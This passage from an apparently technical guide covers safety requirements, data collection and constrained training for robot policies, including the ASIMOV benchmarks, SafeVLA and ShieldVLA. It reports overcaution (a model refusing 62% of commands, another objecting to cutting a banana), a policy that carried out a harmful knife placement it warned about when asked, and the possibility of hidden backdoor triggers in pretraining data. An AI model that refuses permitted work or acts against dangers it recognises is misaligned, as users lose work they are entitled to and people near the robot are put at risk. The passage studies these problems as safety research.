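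| Operation | Runtime limit | The gripper may not exceed 0.25 metres per second within 30 centimetres of a person. |

Training, runtime protection and testing all use the same definition of a dangerous approach, but the numbers need some adjustment. A policy whose true rate of dangerous approaches is exactly 1 in 100 will often score slightly worse in a test, so the developer should train to a lower cost limit, such as 0.005. Runtime protection also needs time to act. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that takes 0.2 seconds to slow down can travel up to 20 centimetres, so it has to start braking when the person is 50 centimetres away. During tests, engineers should count the dangerous movements that the policy commanded, because runtime protection will have prevented many of them.

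The measurable signals here are the gripper's speed and its distance from the nearest person. A simulator provides both exactly, but a real robot has to estimate the distance, and the estimate can be wrong or out of date. Tsai and colleagues point out that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied a specific rule, given the evidence used at that moment. In their hot-drink example, the robot can pass every check and still burn the dog if the rule covers people but not the dog.

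Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone shows how the different forms of a safety requirement can become inconsistent. They measured its distance from obstacles in tests, added a training penalty for getting too close, and set limits on the conditions in which it should fly. But they based the wind limit on the drone's success rate instead of the safety requirement. They called it safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, where it succeeded in 95% of trials, even though it had broken the 0.25-metre distance rule in still air. They left the results of retraining with the new penalty to later work.

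### Writing rules for hazards that nobody can list

A developer can't write a separate requirement for every hazard that depends on context, such as serving peanuts to a guest with an allergy. Developers can instead give a model a robot constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language placed before its instructions. The model then checks whether a proposed action would break those rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes a way to produce the rules in bulk.

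Researchers at Google DeepMind began with ordinary pictures of homes and offices, many from robots' cameras. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The first model then wrote situations and instructions for the new picture, along with rules to prevent the harmful ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

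The researchers combined these rules by adding each one only if the others did not already cover it or conflict with it. They also used a model to find exceptions by repeatedly generating a case in which a rule gave a bad result and amending the rule to fit. For example, a ban on injuring humans might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule allowed for minimising harm.

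To test the constitutions, the researchers built ASIMOV, a set of scenes and instructions, some with human judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. They measured how often the model Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people, both normally and after telling it to swap its ideas of good and bad while still obeying its constitution:

| Rules given to the model | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
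|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is not directly comparable with the 83.6% the model scored without rules, because the two figures measure different things. In normal use the long constitution added about 4 percentage points. Most of its benefit came when the model's own judgement was compromised. Some of the gap may also come from the wording of the test, because the model without rules was asked a vaguer question about whether an instruction was undesirable.

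The long constitution runs to about 300,000 characters, which makes it slow to use and hard to review. A 32-rule version based on science fiction was 24 times shorter and averaged 82.3%. Rules can also be applied too broadly, as in a live demonstration where the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. The researchers want people to review and edit generated rules for each setting, since robots in a factory may have to stop near people, while those in a hospital need to keep working.

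Even at 87.7%, about one judgement in eight is wrong. This error rate combines missed dangers with false alarms, and the questions are not a sample of daily life, so it doesn't estimate how often a robot would fail in a kitchen. But it gives no reason to rely on a constitution where runtime protection may miss only 1 danger in 100.

Later versions of ASIMOV test more of what a robot has to do. Jindal and colleagues' ASIMOV-2.0 added video and limits specific to a robot's body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg." The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in over 90% of written scenarios but did worse on video. Without extra time to reason, the models broke the stated limit in at least 38.6% of cases when asked to point to objects that a robot could safely handle. The team then trained a model on 200 further examples, penalizing it whenever it pointed to a forbidden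 object. The penalty used the same definition of a violation as the test, and the trained model broke the limits less often than any other model.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic for models that direct a robot's other software. It tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). The company reports that its new model stops a humanoid when someone comes near (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). But the model's terms of use forbid using it for safety-critical work (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026).

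A model that can recognise a danger may still ignore it when it controls a robot. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), researchers ran 15 trials of a few hazardous tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, and the policy attempted the harmful action every time. It succeeded in four trials and failed in the rest only because it handled objects badly. When the researchers asked a question about the knife instead, the answer correctly warned that children could cut themselves. A semantic safety requirement should therefore limit what the robot does in test scenes, as well as specify how well its model must answer questions.

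A safety requirement also needs a limit on unnecessary refusals. One model in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* avoided breaking any safety rules in simulation by refusing 62% of commands. For the peanut hazard, a developer could collect scenes with and without an allergic guest, then set one maximum for unsafe servings and another for unnecessary refusals.

### Common errors in safety requirements

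Vague wording is the easiest error to spot. One of the generated constitutions tells the robot to "move slowly and predictably when working near humans." A language model can interpret that sentence, but two testers could watch the same movement and disagree about whether it complied. Specifying a speed and a distance would prevent that disagreement. Verbs such as "avoid", "minimise" and "ensure" cause the same problem unless the requirement also specifies how often the robot may fail.

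Developers also sometimes write an average where they mean a maximum. If an arm touches people 99 times at 10 newtons and once at 500, the average force is 14.9 newtons, which sounds harmless. Averages over tasks can mislead similarly. Suppose a robot performs 1,000 tasks in each of ten homes and makes 100 dangerous approaches, all in the one home with a toddler. Its overall rate is 1 in 100 tasks, but the rate in the toddler's home is 1 in 10. The developer could prevent this by setting a separate limit for homes with small children.

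Some limits can't be traced to a hazard. For example, a rule that the arm must stay 5 centimetres from every cup may have come from an old demonstration or another robot. The rule makes the task harder, and nobody can tell whether relaxing it would be dangerous. Guiochet's method avoids this problem by numbering hazards and table rows. Its recommendation about worst-case battery use includes the number of the hazard it addresses (a patient's fall) and the number of the table row where the analyst found it. A developer who can't trace a limit to a hazard should find the hazard or drop the limit.

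Performance targets can also be mistaken for safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues warn against generic performance measures, but one of their examples requires a model to identify any person in an area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If testers measure accuracy over all images and people appear in only 5% of them, a detector that never reports anyone scores 95% and passes. For the kitchen arm, the useful figure is how often runtime protection fails to detect a person the arm is about to hit.

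## Collecting data that covers hazards as well as tasks

A safety limit on how a robot arm approaches people can shape imitation learning only if the recordings show the arm responding well to people nearby. Most recordings show experts succeeding, so they contain few close calls.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a gripper stopping 2 centimetres from a hand. A policy trained only on smooth, successful demonstrations can't learn what a near miss looks like through its cameras or how to recover from one. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SAFE-GIL* that safe demonstrations don't guarantee a safe policy, because small errors compound. In their tests, recording more demonstrations of the same kind helped only slowly, because a careful expert kept avoiding some of the dangerous positions.

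*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) describes a small drone trained on ordinary demonstrations. The drone correctly backed away from an obstacle but then kept flying backwards, even when a clear opening appeared. Its training data contained very little backward flight.

Recoveries, in which the robot returns to a familiar position so that it can try again, are also rare in shared robot data. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings, and found recoveries in only 3.68% of those episodes.

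### Turning safety requirements into data requirements

Hawkins and colleagues want developers to write requirements for the data as well as for the model, covering relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the kitchen arm's limit on dangerous approaches (fast movements within 30 centimetres of a person), the data requirements might look like this, with invented figures:

| Property | Meaning | Requirement for the kitchen arm |
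|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the robot and its operating domain. | The cameras sit where they will on the finished robot, and the recordings come from kitchens with people at the table. |
| Completeness | The data cover the ways conditions can vary. | The people include adults and children who sit, stand and reach, in daylight and lamplight, with a clean and a steamed-up lens. |
| Accuracy | The measurements and labels are correct. | Each label gives the distance from the gripper to the nearest part of a person's body, to within 2 centimetres. |
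| Balance | Each important condition has enough examples. | Someone is within the arm's reach in at least a fifth of episodes, and a child is in at least a third of those. |

It matters that labellers measure to the nearest part of a person's body. If they measured to the middle of the chest, they might record a person whose hand is 10 centimetres from the gripper as 60 centimetres away, and label a dangerous approach as safe. Labellers also disagree. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

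Covering every combination of conditions quickly requires a lot of data. The conditions in the table make 24 combinations (2 ages × 3 postures × 2 kinds of light × 2 lens states). With five objects in the gripper and four sides of the table, there are 480. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems can't cover everything, but they expect developers to find the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. A lack of examples of children reaching while the lens is steamed up would be hard to justify, because runtime protection that uses the same camera may fail there too.

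A dataset can be balanced by one measure but not by another. Half the episodes might contain a near miss, but if every near miss involves an adult, the policy will learn little about children. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men.

People looking for realistic ways to make the model fail should collect a separate set of verification data and keep it hidden from the model's developers. A log should explain the decisions behind each data set, so that the log can later serve as evidence in a safety case.

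### Logged failures and operator interventions

The robot's own mistakes are a useful source of hazardous examples because they show how the policy actually fails. Hu and colleagues warn that staged failures may not resemble these mistakes.

Amin and colleagues showed that a policy can unlearn a specific mistake this way. Their robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 recorded attempts each, with no new demonstrations or interventions, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. A badly folded shirt is harmless, but using the same method to teach an arm not to hit people's hands could require hundreds of attempts with a hand in the way, so the developer would need a dummy hand.

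An operator can also take over before a failure happens. Hu and colleagues told operators to move the robot back to a familiar position (recovery), then complete the current step (correction). Operators also had to end the episode there, because whatever followed would depend on a mixture of human and robot behaviour. With these rules, the data contained between one and two frames of correction for each frame of recovery. Without the rule to recover first, operators mostly continued the task, and the ratio ranged from three to ten.

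The policy then hung a shirt in 78.3% of trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different robots and policies, but in Hu and colleagues' own tests the method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations. They measured task success, not safety. The kitchen arm could plausibly learn to back away from a knife in the same way, but testing that would require counting knife contacts.

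Operator interventions have limits as a source of data. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that even experts do it inconsistently. The operator has to see the danger in time, which is difficult when the arm moves quickly. Operators also intervene less as the policy improves, which leaves few examples of the rare failures that remain.

### Demonstrations under deliberate disturbance

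SAFE-GIL produces recoveries on purpose. While an expert controls the robot, a computer pushes it towards danger and the expert has to steer it back. In situation x, the expert commands π\*(x), the computer adds a disturbance d(x), and the robot carries out

π\*(x) + d(x).

The data set pairs each situation with only the expert's command, π\*(x), so the policy learns to recover from trouble without learning to imitate the push.

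To choose the push, the computer calculates a safety value for each situation. This is the closest the robot would come to an obstacle if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance. If the value is zero or less, even perfect steering can't guarantee that the robot avoids a collision. The computer pushes in whichever direction lowers the value fastest. It varies the strength at random up to a set maximum, since always pushing at full strength could take the robot too close to the obstacles.

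Ciftci and colleagues tested different maximum pushes in simulation. For a wheeled robot, raising the maximum from 20% to 60% of the steering range cut collisions from 19% of runs to 7%, but the safe runs scored about 6% worse on the expert's own performance measure. For an aircraft steering along a runway by camera, raising it from 10% to 50% cut runway departures from 66% to 11%, but the average squared distance from the centre line grew by about half. Random pushes did not make the policies safer, so the direction of the push mattered.

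A person then flew a small drone between obstacles. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations crashed in 11 of 20 test flights, and the one trained on disturbed demonstrations never crashed. That is a large improvement, although 20 flights without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

The method needs a mathematical model of how the robot moves, and the calculation becomes impractical for complicated robots. Qiu and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty by simulating many possible movements to find the most dangerous push. They also collected the drone demonstrations in simulation, with a program as the expert, so no real drone could crash. On a real drone, their policy completed 9 of 12 flights, compared with 3 of 12 for ordinary imitation.

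If a push is too strong, even the expert may not be able to recover. Ciftci and colleagues found that pushes at 20–30% of the control range gave the best balance between safety and performance, although stronger pushes led to fewer failures in their tests. Both methods also require a formula for what counts as unsafe. A developer could write one for the distance to a hand, but would struggle to write one for serving peanuts to the wrong guest. Neither team tested an arm handling objects, so the benefit for table clearing is unproven.

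### Simulated hazards and the hazard-informed pipeline

In simulation, a developer can put a child's hand in front of the robot arm thousands of times. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes two ways to generate failures in simulation. The first is to add noise to the controls, move objects or script errors, which produces crude mistakes such as knocking things over. The second is to run half-trained versions of the policy, which produces failures much closer to success, such as letting go slightly too early. The second method is better suited to finding near misses, but neither ensures that the failures match the developer's list of hazards.

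Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, start from the hazards instead. Their March 2026 paper uses the example of a humanoid robot in a kindergarten, where a rule says that objects on a table must be at least 10 centimetres from the edge:

| Step | What the developer does | Kindergarten example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare assets | List everything worth protecting, without ranking or filtering. | Children, staff, the robot, the furniture and the school's reputation |
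| 2. List exposures | Describe how each asset could be open to harm, whatever the cause. | An object could fall on a child. |
| 3. Define hazard scenarios | Turn each exposure into a specific chain of events. | The robot puts a can 2 centimetres from the edge, a child bumps the table and the can falls. |
| 4. Generate scenes | Build a 3D model, introduce the failure, vary the scene thousands of times and label the results automatically. | Tables, cans and lighting vary, and each scene gets the label "safe placement" or "edge violation". |
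| 5. Fine-tune | Train models on the labelled scenes. | A model learns to find table edges and overrides a plan that would break the rule. |

Odinokov and Yavorskiy describe a method but report no experiments, so their paper doesn't show whether the method prevents more accidents than ordinary simulated data. The SafeVLA paper, which presents a way to train robots under a safety constraint, does test the effect of leaving out hazardous scenes, but its approach is different from theirs.

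The pipeline's main advantage is that a reviewer can trace a training image back to the hazard it represents. A team that has already done a HAZOP or STPA study has most of the material for the first three steps. But the kindergarten example shows how a hazard can be dropped between steps. The child who bumps the table in step 3 isn't among the variations listed in step 4, and the labels record only whether the can is far enough from the edge. A model could learn the 10-centimetre rule perfectly without anyone checking whether 10 centimetres is enough, which simulating the bump would test.

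### When a simulator is accurate enough

Hawkins and colleagues accept simulated data where real examples would be too dangerous or expensive to collect. They ask developers to record the simulator's settings, identify how it differs from reality and show that the differences don't matter for safety.

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on its use. Ciftci and colleagues used a simplified model of their drone to choose the pushes, which worked well because the real drone still did the flying. When they used the same model to decide when to override an unsafe policy, the drone crashed in 40% of flights through one set of obstacles. The model ignored the delay between a tilt command and the drone's actual tilt.

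Qiu and colleagues checked the simulator more directly by recreating the moment just before a real crash and running the same policy in simulation. The simulated drone avoided the obstacle, so the simulator failed to reproduce the crash it was meant to represent.

A developer of the kitchen arm could do the same with recorded near misses, comparing the real and simulated distances to the dummy hand. A simulator that computes impacts imprecisely, like Fan and colleagues', might match the real distances but not the real contact forces. Its data would then be reasonable for studying dangerous approaches but poor for studying how hard the arm hits.

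### How much failure data to include and how to label it

Adding failure data can make a policy worse. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) describes adding 8,000 failed attempts to the training data for a simulated block-pushing task. Plain imitation learning copied the failures, and its success rate fell from 15.1% to 13.6%. A method that used the failures to train a world model, then trained the policy inside that model, improved from 17.3% to 18.5% on average, though the gain was smaller than the variation between results. These results don't establish a general ratio of failures to successes, so a developer has to try several and measure both success and violations each time.

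The simplest way to keep a policy from copying mistakes is to leave them out of the training data. In episodes where an operator intervened, Hu and colleagues kept the operator's recovery and correction but discarded the robot's own actions. This is safe for imitation learning, but it also removes the record of how the trouble began.

Amin and colleagues' improvement labels let them keep bad actions in their data, and they counted every operator correction as an improvement. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) trained one action generator on successful attempts and another on failures from the policy's own runs. When the robot acts, the method steers it away from actions the failure generator would produce. They report higher success rates, and the method doesn't need a handwritten list of failure types, which may miss mistakes robots make.

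Both methods judge actions by whether they help complete the task, so a fast sweep past a knife can count as an improvement. For safety, each episode needs separate labels for violations that record when each one began. The developer can then keep the good part of an episode, mark the dangerous approach as something to avoid and use the recovery as a demonstration. This takes labellers more time, and distance or contact sensors can automate only part of the labelling.

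### What nobody can check about web data

Developers often can't see the web data behind a pretrained model, so they can't apply any of these checks to it. They may not know whether it contains many pictures of children near hot pans, whether its captions are correct or whether someone has planted harmful text in it.

When developers choose web images or videos, they can check them for privacy problems, missing groups of people and actions the robot can't physically perform. With somebody else's pretrained model, they can only test what it does. Such tests may reveal gaps in what the model recognises, but they are unlikely to find a hidden trigger phrase, because testers would have to guess it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that developers may need ways to detect whether a model has learned from harmful material and to make the model unlearn it. In the meantime, the data log should list the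 pretraining data as unknown, and the limits on the arm's force and speed should not depend on the pretrained model.

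## Training for task success under a safety constraint

A developer can use labels that mark where each violation began to compute a safety cost for each episode. Training then has to balance that cost against task success. The developer can subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed rate, or set a limit on the cost and have the rate adjusted during training to meet it. The developer can also train a second model to recognise when the robot is heading toward a violation, and stop rewarding task progress at those moments.

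In the formulas below, R(π) is the average total reward that the policy π earns per episode, and C(π) is its average safety cost.

### A fixed penalty on the reward

With a fixed penalty, training maximises

R(π) − w × C(π),

where w is the number of reward points that one unit of cost takes away. This works with any reinforcement learning method, which is why developers like it. The difficulty is choosing w. A safety requirement states how many violations are acceptable, and no calculation turns that number into a value of w.

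In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers mostly find the weight by trial and error, and that each trial requires a full training run. One of their examples required removing about half the connections in a neural network, and it took seven runs to find a weight that did this.

Sometimes no weight works. In this invented example, training can produce only the three policies below, a success earns 100 points, and the cost limit is 5.

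| Policy | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Score if w = 6 | Score if w = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 10 | 30 | −30 |
| Careful | 40% | 5 | 10 | −20 |
| Idle | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer wants the careful policy, which is the most successful one within the limit. But the fast policy scores highest for any w below 9, and the idle policy scores highest for any w above 9. At exactly 9, the fast and idle policies tie at zero and the careful policy scores −5, so no value of w makes the careful policy score highest. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a simple mathematical problem.

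Ramirez and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty makes it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. Lowering the penalty weight w from 12 to 6 looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a written limit from 2 violations to 5 plainly changes the requirement. If the training records contain only a penalty weight, a reviewer has no stated limit to check the policy against. They accept penalties for mere preferences, such as smoother movement.

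### A cost limit with an adjustable multiplier

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It lists the possible situations, the actions available, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more safety costs, each with a limit b. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ b.

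To solve it, developers commonly use a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which is a penalty weight that changes during training. The policy learns to raise the quantity

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − b),

while a separate rule moves λ in the direction that lowers it. After each batch of attempts, that rule is

new λ = λ + α × (measured cost − b), or zero if the result is negative.

The step size α controls how quickly λ reacts. With a limit of 2, a step size of 0.05 and a starting value of zero, three batches might go like this:

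| Batch | Measured cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.05 × (12 − 2) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.05 × (6 − 2) = 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.05 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.025 | 0.675 |

After the second batch, each unit of cost takes 0.7 points off the reward. After the third, the policy is within its limit and the penalty starts to fall, but if the cost stayed at 1.5, λ would take another 27 batches to reach zero. This lag can make the cost swing above and below the limit.

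The developer still has to choose a step size, but a poor choice affects how well training solves the problem without changing the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to reach a 70% target. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target, but the multiplier did, with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. On their problem where no fixed weight works, training with the multiplier reached the right solution only with a damped update. They also warn that a policy can satisfy a constraint in training and break it on new data.

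The starting value of λ can also matter when training is short. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes training a VLA for only 20 to 100 updates inside a world model that predicts the robot's camera images. In one task, the VLA succeeded without a collision in 38% of attempts when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

Rare violations are even harder to handle. The kitchen arm's cost is 1 for each task with a dangerous approach, and its training limit is 0.005 per task. In a batch of 32 attempts, a policy exactly at that limit has about an 85% chance of making no dangerous approach, which gives a measured cost of zero. A single dangerous approach raises the measured cost to 0.031, about six times the limit, so λ changes mostly by chance.

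Larger batches help, and so do scenes that always have a person within reach, but those scenes need a different limit. If people are within reach in a fifth of real tasks, and every dangerous approach happens in those tasks, a limit of 0.005 across all tasks becomes 0.005 ÷ 0.2 = 0.025 for these scenes.

### What an average limit permits

A limit on average cost doesn't cap the cost of any single episode. Over 100 episodes, a robot can meet a limit of 2 with a cost of 2 in every episode, or with a cost of 200 in one episode and zero in the rest. The multiplier is updated using only the average, so the update can be the same for a robot that often brushes a chair and one that occasionally wrecks a room.

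In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how high the cost of bad episodes can get. They trained simulated driving policies using a standard multiplier method, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. In the densest traffic, 31.6% of test episodes had a cost above 100. Those episodes alone put the average above 31, so the policies exceeded the limit. One reason may be that the policies received a cost only at the moment of a collision, so they had no direct warning when a car was heading for a barrier.

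A developer can change what the average measures. One option is to cap the cost at 1 per task, as with the kitchen arm, so that the average is the share of tasks with a dangerous approach. This keeps clean episodes from masking a terrible one, but it also scores a task with one dangerous approach the same as a task with twenty. Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. In the example with one disastrous episode in 100, that average would be 40.

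### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues applied the multiplier method to a VLA for a wheeled robot with one arm. They started from SPOC, a policy trained by imitation, and trained it further with reinforcement learning in simulated homes. The robot had 600 steps to find an object (navigation), pick one up, or do both (fetching).

They defined violations with safety predicates, which are rules that a program can answer with yes or no:

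| Predicate | Violation | How the program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a confined space. | It compares the number of reachable and unreachable points nearby. |
| Blind spot | The robot hits something it saw earlier but can't see now. | It looks for the object in a list of recently seen ones. |
| Fragile collection | The robot disturbs items that stand close together. | It groups movable objects by position and looks for changes after contact. |
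| Critical point | The robot upsets a precariously placed object, such as a knife on an edge. | It gives every object a tiny push to find the unstable ones, then restores the scene. |
| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches something like a lit stove. | It compares contacts with a list of dangerous objects. |

Each violation adds 1 to the cost, whether the robot bumps a door or knocks down a knife. A robot that keeps pushing against a wall adds 1 at every step. None of the five predicates concerns a person.

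To provoke violations, Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. They compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains the same starting policy for performance only, and with FLaRe-RS, which adds a fixed penalty. They tested each task in 171 to 200 homes that the policies had not trained in. The success rates count attempts with violations as successes:

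| Policy | Navigation: success | Navigation: cost | Picking up: success | Picking up: cost | Fetching: success | Fetching: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (starting policy) | 43% | 13.504 | 86% | 10.288 | 14% | 13.97 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.356 | 91.2% | 7.076 | 60.5% | 43.364 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75% | 4.755 | 91.8% | 7.496 | 45% | 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.854 | 92.8% | 0.372 | 63.7% | 8.084 |

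Training for performance alone made the robot far better at fetching but tripled the safety cost of each attempt. The fixed penalty reduced the cost of navigation and fetching but clearly lowered success on both, and it did not reduce the cost of picking up. SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the highest success of the four policies on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried several other fixed penalties, but none that met the cost limit produced as high a success rate as the adjustable multiplier.

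The paper's headline figure is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This matches the reduction in total cost across the three tasks, from 62.796 for FLaRe to 10.310. Fetching accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total, so it has the largest effect on the figure. The reductions on the individual tasks are 85%, 95% and 81%, which average 87%, so summing the costs didn't exaggerate the improvement.

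#### The cost limit and the sum of violations

The cost limit is a weaker part of the study. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of the cost that the baseline, FLaRe, reached, which for navigation was 0.2 × 11.5982, or about 2.3 per attempt. They say this is common practice and avoids an arbitrary number. But the limit isn't based on a hazard, and a less safe baseline would have produced a looser one. A developer who copies this approach can show that a robot's cost is at most a fifth of the baseline's, but not that the robot is safe enough for a kitchen.

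It is also unclear whether SafeVLA met its limit for fetching. If the limit was 20% of FLaRe's cost in the table, it was about 8.67. The paper reports SafeVLA's cost as 8.084 in its main results, which is below that limit, but as 8.984 in another table, which is above it.

Adding all violations together can hide a serious one. In a breakdown by predicate, corners and blind spots made up 96% of FLaRe's cost. SafeVLA reduced both sharply, but the cost for touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065 per attempt. That increase is tiny and possibly due to a single incident, but training on the summed cost does little to discourage it. A separate limit and multiplier for each hazard would discourage it more. The SafeVLA paper's general formula allows this, although the training procedure it describes adds the costs together and uses one multiplier.

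Limiting the average safety cost was less of a problem here than in the driving study. In the paper's analysis of individual attempts, none of SafeVLA's had a safety cost above 10, and its highest was about 1/35 of FLaRe's highest. The training didn't require every attempt to stay this low, and a rare disaster can easily fail to show up in a few hundred attempts. Zhang and colleagues name conditional value at risk as a future improvement.

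#### What happened without hazards, and in unfamiliar conditions

To see how much the hazardous scenes mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the navigation training in simple one-room scenes without those hazards. The cost rose from 1.854 to 5.01, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty, and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Both runs used the same multiplier, so a constraint does little about hazards the robot never meets in training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hazards, though, because one-room scenes are also poor practice for finding an object in a home with several rooms, which may explain much of the lost success.

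Other tests changed the scenes' colours, lighting or materials, or all three together. The navigation cost averaged 2.94 across these four conditions and exceeded the training limit of 2.3 in each. New colours almost doubled the cost of fetching, to 15.337. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety gains largely survived, which is fair as a comparison with FLaRe. But these results show that training a policy under a cost limit does not ensure that a robot will stay within it when its surroundings look different.

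Changing the instructions affected SafeVLA's success more than its safety cost. Garbled text cut its navigation success to 29.6% but raised its cost only to 2.547. When the instructions used synonyms, SafeVLA's cost was 2.510, while FLaRe's rose to 41.475.

In the most extreme test, the goals and instructions were so unfamiliar that almost every attempt failed. FLaRe kept colliding with things and had an average safety cost of 71.68. SafeVLA explored for a while and then often moved very little, and its average cost was 2.20. Stopping is usually the right response for a robot that can't do its job. The result also partly addresses the worry that a robot is only as safe as it is competent, since SafeVLA's cost stayed low even though it almost never succeeded.

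Zhang and colleagues also tested five new predicates that a language model had proposed, such as hitting walls or getting stuck at doors. SafeVLA's total cost on them was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. The original predicates already caught 95% to 100% of the same violations, so this result is weaker evidence of general caution than it seems. The team also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot and reports that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but gives no success or violation rates.

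### Gating with a learned safety critic

A multiplier penalises violations everywhere at the same rate, including in an empty room where the robot could safely hurry. Gating applies the safety objective only where the robot is in danger, which requires detecting danger before a violation happens.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, provides one. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in situation s, such as the distance to a hand minus the smallest distance allowed. It is negative during a violation. The value of the situation is the worst margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

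V(s) = max over policies of [min over future times t of ℓ(s at time t)].

A state s is feasible if V(s) is zero or more, which means some policy can keep the robot safe from there. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines feasibility this way, with the signs reversed. An arm moving at full speed towards a hand may still have a positive margin but a negative value, because it can no longer stop in time.

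SAFE-GIL's safety value works on the same principle, but the computer calculates it from a mathematical model of the robot. For a VLA that acts on camera images, developers usually have no such model. They train a safety critic instead, a second network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. It learns from

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × min{ℓ(s), the best Q in the next situation},

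where γ is slightly less than 1. Suppose the arm's margin is 0.30 metres, but even the best next action has a value of −0.10. With γ = 0.99,

Q = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × (−0.10) = −0.096.

The critic learns to rate an action as dangerous before anything has gone wrong. Repeating the calculation extends this danger rating to earlier moments. The formula keeps the worst margin instead of adding the margins up, so a long safe stretch can't offset one collision.

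The gate compares Q with a threshold δ. When Q is above δ, the policy trains on the task reward alone. When Q is at or below δ, the policy trains to choose actions with a higher Q instead. Earlier work made a similar distinction. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes maximising reward among policies that stay safe at every future step, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys methods that learn separate behaviour for feasible and infeasible situations.

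This method depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly rates a situation as safe, the policy gets no safety signal there, whereas a multiplier would still penalise the violation. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) describes a related method and cautions that its learned version does not by itself guarantee safety. Training the policy and the safety values together can also be unstable.

### ShieldVLA

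*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) fine-tunes VLAs with a gate that works only during training, so the finished policy runs without a separate filter. The method still has a multiplier that follows a cost limit, but the multiplier scales only the safety objective in situations that the critic rates as dangerous.

The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image. Tayal and Nambi got it from a vision-language model, which scored each image against a rubric, a set of questions with described answer levels. For a small wheeled robot, the model rated five things from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst):

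| Question | Weight | Example score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Is the robot heading towards it? | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Is there contact, or is it about to happen? | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Could part of an obstacle be out of view? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| How little room is there to get around it? | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The example scores are invented and add up to 9.4 out of 19. A simple formula then converts the total into a margin, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. To fit the formula, Tayal and Nambi needed only one label per episode, for whether anything unsafe had happened. They treated every image from an unsafe episode as unsafe, including the harmless ones at the beginning.

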